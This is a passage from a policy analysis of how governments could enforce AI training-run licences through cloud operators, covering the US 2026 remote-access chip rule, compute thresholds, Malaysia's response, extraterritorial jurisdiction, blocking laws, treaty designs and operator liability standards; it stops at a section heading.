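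The US government first tried to deal with risky cloud customers by having providers identify them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers were, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers anonymously. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the department to also require reports on foreign customers that trained powerful AI models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address and payment details, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. The rule was still a proposal a year later, when Trump returned to office and revoked the 2023 order. The rule would have applied to American providers even for chips inside the United States, but not to a Malaysian company that rented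 out its own Nvidia chips.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have let BIS control remote access to a chip much as it controls shipments. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. BIS acted in November 2026 under an older law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have rationed the chips themselves. Published in the last week of the Biden administration, it extended licensing to the whole world and also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains that most countries outside a group of close allies could have imported about 50,000 high-end AI chips, or twice as many if their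 governments reached an agreement with the US. The 100,000-chip cluster for the example run would have used up a country's whole doubled quota.

After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts of it still reflected official policy, according to Morrison Foerster. The November 2026 rule formally removes most of it, including the control on model weights.

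Meanwhile, the US government had begun to allow some chip sales to China. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to examine every shipment and limits China to half as much of a product as American customers receive. Chinese buyers must also screen their remote users, but a data center in Malaysia might have no such duty, even if its chips are better.

### Megaspeed and the making of the rule

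Two concerns about AI chips in Southeast Asia led to the November rule. Some chips may have been smuggled from the region's data centers to China. Others stayed in the data centers, but Chinese customers used them over the internet, which BIS had considered lawful since 2009.

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider that could not account for all its Nvidia chips, made the first worry hard for Washington to ignore. According to reports cited in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the rule appeared, after revelations about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department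 answer its critics.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS still has to interpret the rule and decide on licences.

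The rule is "interim final", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to object or suggest changes, so some of the details below may change.

### What the rule requires

The central provision, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, applies to exports from the United States, shipments between other countries, and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains the provision's purpose, and law firms have described its details.

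The provision covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that manufacturers also sell separately. US export law often ignores American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster points out that the provision has no such minimum, so a covered US chip inside a foreign-made server still counts. An operator whose chips fall outside US export law would not need the licence.

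A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to supply a large amount of compute to a customer from a listed country. As a legal term, "knowledge" covers more than certainty. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting the chips to a reseller that it knows will pass on access to such a customer.

The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Perkins Coie counted 22 listed countries in 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company would therefore count as Chinese. The location of the data center makes no difference, although some news reports said the rule applied to data centers inside the embargoed countries.

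This test is simpler than the ownership rule for sanctions because nobody has to add up shares, but it may also be easier to avoid. A start-up that moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore, and had no parent company in China, might no longer be covered even if its founders, staff and investors stayed the same. BIS seems aware of this weakness, since it expects data centers and exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. However, a Chinese shareholder is not necessarily a parent company, and operators will have to work out what to do when they find a Chinese shareholder but no Chinese parent.

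**Later changes of use.** The duty continues after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local companies and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It would then need a licence, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. In this respect the rule is much closer to a licence check than ordinary export controls are, because the operator has to reconsider whether it needs a licence with each large new customer.

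BIS reached this result through its long-standing power over transfers, which include a new use for the chips within the same country. It did not declare cloud computing an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which fairly summarizes its effect but not its legal basis. Wiley Rein's lawyers think the rule substantially narrows the old position but doesn't entirely reverse it.

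The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed. An operator cannot stay below it by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings if the buildings are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance work and copy data to function as one. A network connection can be enough to link them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to keep the compute that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest.

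The method of adding up compute across customers may matter as much as the method of adding it up across buildings. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s would be under the limit individually but over it together. BIS refers to compute supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and lists the method of aggregation among the main subjects on which the industry should comment.

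**Existing services.** An operator that was already supplying more than the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against any operator that continues without one. The example run also lasts 90 days, so a Chinese developer that already had 100,000 chips in November could complete a run of that size before the deadline.

BIS also makes claims about whether some earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. The firm advises companies that may have to defend such deals, so it has an interest in calling them contestable. Still, an operator that followed BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions would understandably object if BIS later called its business unlawful.

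Operators need no licence to supply computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS argues that these systems are less of a threat to national security. Because the exception depends on what the customer does, an operator would have to recognise different workloads. It could not tell from signs of training alone that a customer had switched from recommenders to a language model.

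Under the rest of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the deliveries, which Stan says it must do monthly. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so an American company's data center in Malaysia would still need a licence to supply a large Chinese customer.

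BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals to Chinese companies outright. Operators cannot yet know how many licences BIS will grant.

### How much compute 12,000,000 TPP represents

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

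990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the result is the same. This avoids the ambiguity of a limit in FLOP that has no rule on number formats. Perkins Coie's figures imply the same value for a high-end chip, since 790,000,000 TPP divided by 50,000 chips is 15,800.

For a whole cluster, exporters add up the TPP of every chip, according to a copy of the export regulations published by CustomsMobile. The threshold is therefore:

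12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

In 90 days at 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table compares this with limits in the abandoned Diffusion Rule. These included an exception for small orders, capped at 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

| Amount of compute | TPP | H100s | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
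|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for remote access, 2026 | 12 million | 760 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a country | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Cluster for the example run, or a country's doubled quota | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The cluster for the example run is about 132 times the threshold. A customer that stayed just under the threshold would need 32 years to complete that run, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule is therefore very cautious if its purpose is to prevent frontier training. It will also affect many companies that only want to serve users. BIS intends this because it wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training.

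An operator can work out a customer's TPP from the contract before it switches anything on, without estimating how hard the chips will work.

But TPP, like any limit on cluster size, doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A Chinese company could use 750 chips for five years without a licence, performing about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but would need a licence to use 800 chips for a week.

The provision on linked data centers would stop a customer from renting 500 chips in each of two connected buildings, but it may not stop a customer from splitting a training run among many separate operators. It is unclear whether BIS would treat those operators' data centers as linked if the customer's own software made them work on one model.

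### How close the rule comes to a licence check

The rule shows that a government can, at least on paper, place duties on operators in other countries without an international treaty. It does this through the chips, since even an operator in Johor or Oslo with no US office holds American technology and probably wants to buy more. This does not settle whether US law can lawfully apply to such an operator.

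The rule also shows that legislators can act before operators can reliably detect workloads. Apart from the exception for recommenders, an operator needs to know only how many chips a customer has and where the customer's ultimate parent is based. Checking AI licences is still very different, however.

| | US remote-access rule | Check on AI licences |
|---|---|---|
| When someone needs a licence | A customer from a listed country gets more than 12,000,000 TPP abroad | Any developer starts a run above the threshold |
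| Who applies for it | The seller of the chips or the operator | The developer |
| What the operator has to establish | The customer's headquarters and ultimate parent | That the licence is genuine and covers the run |
| What the authority considers | US national security and foreign policy | Whether this developer may safely carry out this run |
| Which developers are free of it | Those based anywhere else | Those below the threshold |

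The operator usually applies for the licence itself, so it doesn't have to judge whether a customer's licence is genuine. This makes forged licences a smaller problem than they were in sales of radioactive material, although a customer can still lie about its parent company. An AI licensing authority could get similar protection against forgery by sending each licence directly to the operator as well as to the developer.

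The rule would be a poor safety measure by itself. It covers a Chinese hospital that wants 1,000 chips to run an existing model, but not a British or American company that wants 100,000 chips to train the most dangerous model in the world. BIS's description of the rule includes no requirement to test a model or explain what a training run is for. A licence for a Chinese developer would mean that BIS saw no unacceptable threat to American interests, which does not establish that the run was safe.

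The restriction also leaves out a good deal of rented compute. BIS describes it as applying to overseas data centers, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to be outside it. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 would at least have required the provider to identify that customer. If the US government wanted operators to enforce AI licences, it would need something like both rules, one for American providers at home and one for whoever holds American chips abroad.

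The rule's purpose may also make international cooperation harder. China is unlikely to accept a licensing system that it sees as an extension of American export controls. Operators that already screen out Chinese customers for the US government might struggle to convince the Chinese government that they would treat a Chinese developer's international licence fairly. However, these operators would already have the staff, records and habits needed to check licences.

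### The first weeks

Investors reacted quickly to the rule, and shares in Malaysian data-center companies fell sharply on 17 November. One of them, MN Holdings, fell as much as 19.35% during the day (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026). Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), so it had more to lose than most countries.

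The best early sign of how companies responded is a count by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. By 5 December it had found $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 720,000 H100s for a year. Operators and their customers seem to have taken the rule seriously well before the February deadline.

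But it does not show that they are complying. A delayed contract may go ahead once BIS grants a licence, or the customer may find a supplier that checks customers less carefully. Some of the lost business may even have been lawful, since a nervous operator could refuse a customer whose links to China were too weak to matter, as banks do when they avoid whole countries. Nobody knows yet how much of the total each of these explains.

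SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to adapt by training their models in China and running them in data centers abroad. That might suit the rule's drafters, who are especially worried about training, but only if China is short of chips. SemiAnalysis also says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. At about 1,470 watts for each H100 and its share of other equipment, this would equal the computing power of roughly a million H100s, or more if many of the chips are newer models. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though within Epoch's range. If the figure is right, Chinese developers who lose access to rented chips abroad have a substantial supply at home, where no operator is likely to check customers for the US government.

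Malaysia's government has been cooperative but uncertain. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-center operators to comply. He was also asking Washington what the licensing requirements meant for operators that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). This is the central question for any cloud provider. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once it had official word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

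Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule because it did not know who had the chips. The minister asked the United States for the names of the companies importing them (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). American exporters have sales records, and BIS will receive monthly reports on deliveries to US companies in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government, whose inspectors could visit the buildings, has neither. An international licensing scheme would have the same problem if one country kept the register of chips and another had to act on it.

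Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies on 1 December but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is hard to reconcile with section 744.24, which applies to anyone who holds the chips, whatever their nationality. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include restricting imports from those countries, tightening controls on the chips they buy, and lowering their status in the US export system. Washington has not offered Malaysia an exception for other investors, so Malaysia could face serious consequences if it makes one.

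## Legal reach over data centers in other countries

A government can usually give orders to any data center on its own soil. To stop an unlicensed training run abroad, it has to work through the company that operates the data center, that company's parent, or the chips. The United States can do this more easily than any other country, because American companies operate about half of the known data-center projects elsewhere, by value, and most AI chips depend on American technology. But other governments can forbid companies from obeying foreign orders, and the European Union and China have both passed laws for this purpose. Under a licensing treaty that some countries had not joined, an operator might receive one order to refuse a developer and another to serve it.

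### Where the chips are and who runs them

Cloud providers group their data centers into regions, each a cluster of linked sites near a city, and customers choose the region where their work runs. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used these regions to make the first map of AI chips for rent. They checked the websites and ordering pages of six large providers, three American and three Chinese, to see which of five Nvidia chips each region offered in October 2023. A follow-up census added three European providers, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

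| | United States | China | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with AI chips, 2023 | 22 | 27 | 52 | 101 |
| Regions with the A100, the H100's predecessor, 2023 | 18 | 9 | 21 | 48 |
| Regions with the H100, 2023 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Regions with AI chips, follow-up census | 26 | 22 | 84 | 132 |

The 132 regions in the follow-up census were in 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had chips suited to training. The only host in South America was Brazil, and the only one in Africa was South Africa. Most countries therefore host no large public cloud with AI chips that their government could order to check a licence.

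These counts give a region with a few dozen chips the same weight as one with 100,000, because providers keep the quantities secret. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes this as the method's main limitation. The equal weighting makes China look much closer to the United States in AI compute than it is. In July 2026, China had only three of the 60 largest AI data centers in operation or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

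A data center's operator is often a foreign company. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 data-center projects, built or planned, in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment, which the study used as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total by investment, probably an underestimate because little is public about data centers in China. Projects worth 36% of total investment had no identifiable operator, so the American share of the sample could be between 48% and 84%. Data collection ended in 2024, before much of the current building boom.

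By a rough calculation, counting American operators abroad as well as sites in the United States raises the US government's reach from 54% of the world's computing capacity to about 76%. The 54% is an estimate cited by Richardson and colleagues, and the calculation assumes that American companies run 48% of the rest (54 + 0.48 × 46 ≈ 76). Using Carnegie's figure for AI clusters and the 56% for AI projects would give about 89%. The measures don't quite match, so these sums are only indicative, but they suggest that the US government would have to rely on the chips or on diplomacy for between a tenth and a quarter of the world's compute.

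Nvidia designed most of the chips in the follow-up census, and factories in Taiwan made the vast majority. A country with its own data centers and cloud companies would therefore still depend on foreign suppliers for chips. In the census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had both.

### Four grounds for giving an order

A state has the clearest authority over conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. In July 2026, France's highest administrative court upheld an order from the French media regulator to Cloudflare, an American network company, under EU sanctions against Russia. The order concerned Cloudflare's service for translating website names into numerical addresses in France. EU DisinfoLab (2026) considers the ruling important because it lets governments enforce EU sanctions through internet infrastructure companies as well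 as publishers and platforms. A licensing authority would use cloud operators similarly. It could also inspect sites on its own territory, but would need permission to do so abroad.

States also claim authority over their own companies abroad. In 2013, US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover them. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. This law requires cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it, so the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the old law had applied to data stored abroad.

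Like the United States, Britain and the EU have procedures for obtaining data stored in another country, according to Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*. Such laws only make companies hand over information. The CLOUD Act might help American investigators obtain an operator's records of an unlicensed run in Ireland, but Congress would have to pass another law to make the operator refuse the run.

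A foreign subsidiary is usually a separate company under local law, but the parent company's government can order the parent to use its control over the subsidiary. In 2025 a Quebec court held that TD Bank had enough control over a foreign subsidiary to have to produce the subsidiary's records. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer, mentions this ruling while criticizing an Ontario decision that went further. In the Ontario case, police wanted information about the customers behind four internet addresses at OVHcloud, a French cloud company. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary has no technical access to the parent's data, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*.

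The Ontario judge ordered the French parent to produce the data anyway, because its business in Canada gave it a "virtual presence" there. The lawyer objects that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that Canada could have used its legal-assistance treaty with France, which had offered to speed up the request. If other courts followed the Ontario judge, a cloud company that did business in one member country of a licensing treaty might have to obey that country's court orders about its data centers anywhere in the world.

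The fourth ground is the origin of the goods. Under the US foreign direct product rule, American export law can apply to a product that has never been in the United States. In outline, it applies if:

1. specified American technology or software went into making the product, or the factory relied on equipment made with them
2. the product is of a controlled type, such as an advanced AI chip
3. the product is going to a destination or user that the rule covers.

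The rule covers advanced AI chips sent anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule on remote access did not change this. A chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Norwegian data center can therefore fall under American law even if no American company buys, sells or operates it. Few other countries could copy this approach. The Netherlands might, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

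### Laws against obeying foreign laws

A blocking law forbids companies from complying with certain foreign laws. The EU's version dates from 1996 and lists those laws in an annex. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption if ignoring them would seriously harm it.

The leading case concerns Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank which has a branch in Germany and bought telecommunications services from Telekom Deutschland. Telekom's parent group earned about half of its turnover in the United States. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with listed Iranian companies even outside American territory. The EU added the American law to the annex of its blocking statute, which lists foreign laws that EU companies may not comply with unless exempted. Telekom then cancelled all its contracts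 with the bank before they expired, without giving reasons or obtaining an exemption.

The bank sued, and a German court ordered Telekom to continue the service until the ordinary notice period ended. On appeal, a court in Hamburg asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the blocking law. The press release on the ruling, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), summarises the answer:

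- The ban on complying with American law applies even if no American authority has given the company a specific order.
- A company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if it appears to have been obeying the American law, it has to prove that it wasn't.
- A court can annul the cancellation, provided this does not cause the company disproportionate economic loss.

The Hamburg court had to weigh the likelihood and size of Telekom's losses against the purpose of the blocking law. It could also hold it against Telekom that the company had not sought an exemption. Telekom therefore could not know in advance which government it would have to disobey. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2021, three years after the cancellation, whereas the example run takes 90 days. In a similar dispute over compute, an early court order to continue or stop the service would probably matter more than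 the final judgment.

The EU's ban on obeying certain foreign laws would cover a foreign AI licensing law only if the EU added that law to the ban's annex. If it did, a cloud company could not easily protect itself by writing the licence requirement into its contracts, because a court would still ask whether the company was obeying the foreign law.

China adopted its blocking rules in 2021 but issued no order under them until 2 May 2026. The order forbids compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, regardless of their parent companies' policies. Companies that disobey risk fines, and customers can sue them. Two weeks later, China used a new regulation to block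 parts of an EU investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Debevoise thinks this regulation may also apply outside China.

Private lawsuits have begun too. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes how the Chinese energy company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks over a payment of about $40 million, which the banks had frozen or turned over to OFAC, the US sanctions office. Both cases are pending. Haiyue is not under sanctions, so a company that enforces sanctions can apparently be sued by a customer they don't target. A cloud operator that stopped an unlicensed run in China might likewise be sued by other companies using the same cluster.

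These disputes can also lead the governments that started them to reconsider. After a state visit to China in May, President Trump reportedly considered lifting the sanctions on the refineries. The Dutch government took emergency powers over the chip company Nexperia in September 2025, and days later China stopped Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting some products. The Dutch minister suspended the government's order in November, citing progress in talks with China. A government might similarly drop a licensing case against an operator to settle a trade dispute.

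Foreign courts give a blocking law less weight if nobody enforces it. France's blocking law forbids French companies to give foreign authorities sensitive information outside official channels. According to the Law Gazette, foreign courts doubted that the law had much effect because France hardly ever prosecuted anyone, so in 2022 the French government assigned a dedicated agency to help companies apply it. The agency confirmed that the law applied to OVHcloud's data, but the Ontario judge still saw no real risk of prosecution and upheld the order. The lawyer who criticised the decision expected an appeal.

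Data-protection law can restrict what operators report. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify handing over personal data. A licence check may require the names of a developer's owners and directors, which are personal data, as well as its chip-hours, which are not. A treaty could solve this by providing a legal channel for such requests.

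### Clouds that promise independence

Many governments want "sovereign clouds", which are meant to keep data and operations out of foreign control, and American companies also sell them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can give a country more control over its computing and data, but often only change how it depends on foreign suppliers.

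How much a sovereign cloud limits American legal reach depends on who runs it. Microsoft is still subject to American law when it stores European data in Europe, because it is an American company. Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom have announced a sovereign AI cloud in which Telekom is the local partner. If Telekom operates it, the United States cannot claim jurisdiction based on the operator's nationality, but it can still claim jurisdiction based on the origin of the chips. To avoid that claim too, a country would need chips made without American technology.

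Host governments may object even when they have no blocking law, as Malaysia's prime minister did to part of the November rule. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Similar objections to an American licensing order seem likely, although China had used its blocking rules only against sanctions and an investigation.

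### An unlicensed run in a non-member state

Suppose a licensing treaty is in force and the United States has joined. An American cloud company runs a cluster of 100,000 H100s through a subsidiary in a country that has not joined. A local developer wants to rent the whole cluster for 90 days but has no licence, because its government does not recognise the treaty.

The treaty organisation probably could not order a provider to refuse an unlicensed run, since treaties normally bind governments rather than companies. The host government could, but it has no licensing law and may want the run to succeed. That leaves the United States, which could pass a law forbidding American companies to supply unlicensed runs anywhere and holding parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries. It could also allow chip exports only on the condition that the chips are used for licensed runs. The existing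 remote-access rule would help only if the developer's country were on its list. Other treaty members could put pressure on the parent company if it did business in their countries.

The host government could respond with a blocking order and fines, and the developer could sue for damages. A local court might order the subsidiary to provide the service. Local managers would be the most exposed, because they are subject to the host's laws and the parent company may not be able to protect them. China's rules, for example, allow the government to restrict people from entering or leaving the country.

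The company's choice would depend on when it discovered the problem. Before signing a contract, it could say that it had no capacity to spare, though this would be less convincing if 100,000 chips then stood idle for months. In the experiments by Findley and colleagues, firms usually avoided sanctioned customers by not replying, and a host government would find it hard to punish a company for that.

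Stopping a run after it had begun would be much harder. A local court could order the company to continue while it heard the case, and another third of the run would be completed each month. If the parent company controlled the cluster from the United States, it could switch the cluster off before the court acted, but its local staff would suffer the consequences. The parent could also sell the subsidiary to a local buyer, which would solve its own problem but allow the run to finish. An American law would therefore have to require permission for such a sale.

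In most countries the company would probably obey Washington. The $432 million it would earn from the run is much less than BNP Paribas's penalties for breaking American sanctions. Telekom also cancelled its contracts despite the EU's ban, though it had a lot of American business to protect. An operator with most of its customers in the host country might choose differently.

A change of ownership or chips would make the case much harder for the United States. If a local company owned the cluster, the United States could base an order only on the origin of the chips. If that company used Huawei chips, the United States would have to rely mainly on diplomacy or wider sanctions.

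### Three designs for a treaty

| Design | What happens in the case above | Main weakness | Effect on a large non-member with its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members bind operators on their own soil | Nobody has to refuse the run | Developers can move to non-members | It keeps its own data centers but needs licences to rent in member states |
| Members also bind their companies' foreign subsidiaries | The US government orders refusal, and the host may forbid it | Conflicting orders; local competitors can take the business | Reaches only the foreign-owned clusters there, which it can protect with a blocking law |
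| Members deny chips to places that do not check | The cluster may never get built, but one already there can still run | Punishes lawful users; encourages smuggling and rival chip makers | Slows its growth but leaves it enough chips for some frontier runs |

Limiting the duty to data centers in member countries would be the simplest design to enforce. Each operator would have one government to obey on this matter, and that government could inspect the site. If all 33 countries in the follow-up census joined, the duty would cover every AI region of the nine providers. The 24 countries with training chips would matter most. But the census leaves out private clusters and smaller providers, and companies could build new data centers in countries that did not join.

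Binding foreign subsidiaries would immediately close part of this gap, because American companies already operate much of the capacity abroad. The gap could reopen as customers moved to local operators and governments paid for sovereign clouds. Treaty members could promise not to use blocking laws against one another's licence orders, and give the host country the first chance to act. A non-member would not be bound by that promise, so the company in the worked case would still face two conflicting orders.

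Denying chips, as in the club approach of Trager and others, would take effect before a developer asked an operator to host a run. It would require cooperation from the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment, and it would affect a hospital in a non-member state as much as a reckless developer. A club might meet less resistance than the AI Diffusion Rule did, especially if small orders remained exempt, because any country could end the restriction on it by adopting the checks.

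None of the designs could reliably stop a frontier run in a country like China. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 28 times the compute that the example run needs. Denying China chips would still limit how many such runs it could do. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. China could also rent compute to developers from other non-member states. In eight of the countries that Richardson and colleagues studied, Chinese companies already accounted for all the investment whose operator was known.

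A treaty would therefore need to give such a country a reason to join. China might accept checks by its own operators and inspectors if the United States accepted the same, but it would have little reason to accept a system in which American companies decided whether a Chinese licence was good enough.

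## Operators' duties, protections and penalties

An operator that supplies an unlicensed training run may have colluded with the developer, skipped a routine check or trusted a convincing forged licence. If the law imposed the same huge fine in every case, operators would turn away small customers with valid licences, and the most lucrative unlicensed runs would still be tempting. It would be better to protect operators that consulted the official register and followed up warning signs, and to tie fines to the value of the contract. Export controls already do some of this. A California bill that nearly became law in 2024 would have set very low fines, at most $50,000 for an operator's first violation.

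### Four standards of fault

Under strict liability, a firm is liable for a violation even if it had no way of knowing about it. US sanctions apply this standard to civil penalties, so OFAC can fine a bank for an honest mistake, though it usually seeks much less from a firm that had good controls and reported itself. Under this standard, no amount of checking would fully protect an operator from liability. The operator would confirm each licence with the authority, probably buy insurance, and set its systems to cut customers off just before they reached their compute limit.

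A duty of reasonable care makes a firm liable only if it was less careful than it should have been. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied this standard to AI developers. Both houses passed it in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it a month later, as CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. If the same standard applied to operators, a court might ask whether an operator had consulted the register and whether its rivals checked more thoroughly, though comparing rivals does little good if the whole industry is lax.

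Many US export controls depend on what a firm knew. BIS (2025) warned in a May policy statement that a firm may need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if the firm has "knowledge" that the provider will train AI models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses the same word. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer it if a firm disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them, for example if a sales manager stopped asking questions for fear of the answers. The law firm Hughes Hubbard sees BIS's 2025 documents as groundwork for more enforcement based on high probability, but the regulations do not specify how high the probability must be.

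The government can also give firms knowledge by publishing information. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* observes that BIS did this in 2025 when it announced that certain Huawei chips were probably in breach of US rules. A licensing authority could do the same by warning every operator about a forged licence.

According to Morrison Foerster, the test under the November rule is what the company knew at the time of the transaction. That test is simple to apply to a sale of chips, but an operator supplies compute continuously and may learn of a breach halfway through a run. A licensing law should therefore make it a separate violation to keep supplying compute after learning of a breach.

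The mildest standard makes a firm liable only after notice. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts websites is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out, usually through a complaint. It has no general duty to search for it. This standard works better for web pages than for training runs, because the developer may have already copied the model by the time an operator stops the run.

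| Standard | If the licence turns out to be false | If the run exceeds its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Operator is liable, however good the forgery | Liable from the first FLOP over the limit |
| Reasonable care | Liable if a careful operator would have found out, for example by consulting the register | Liable if it failed to track the customer's use or acted too slowly |
| Knowledge | Liable if it knew, or avoided finding out | Liable in most cases, because its own billing records show the use |
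| Notice | Liable if it carries on after the authority has told it | Liable if it carries on after the authority has told it |

All of these standards require an operator to stop supplying compute once it learns of a breach. They differ in how hard the operator must look for breaches.

A law can also combine strict liability with liability based on fault. An exporter that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence can face a civil fine regardless of what it knew, while many rules on how customers use chips apply only if the exporter has knowledge of that use. A licensing law could make operators strictly liable for failing to consult the register, which is entirely within their control, but punish them for a customer's lie only if they knew about it or were careless.

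### What a careful operator would check

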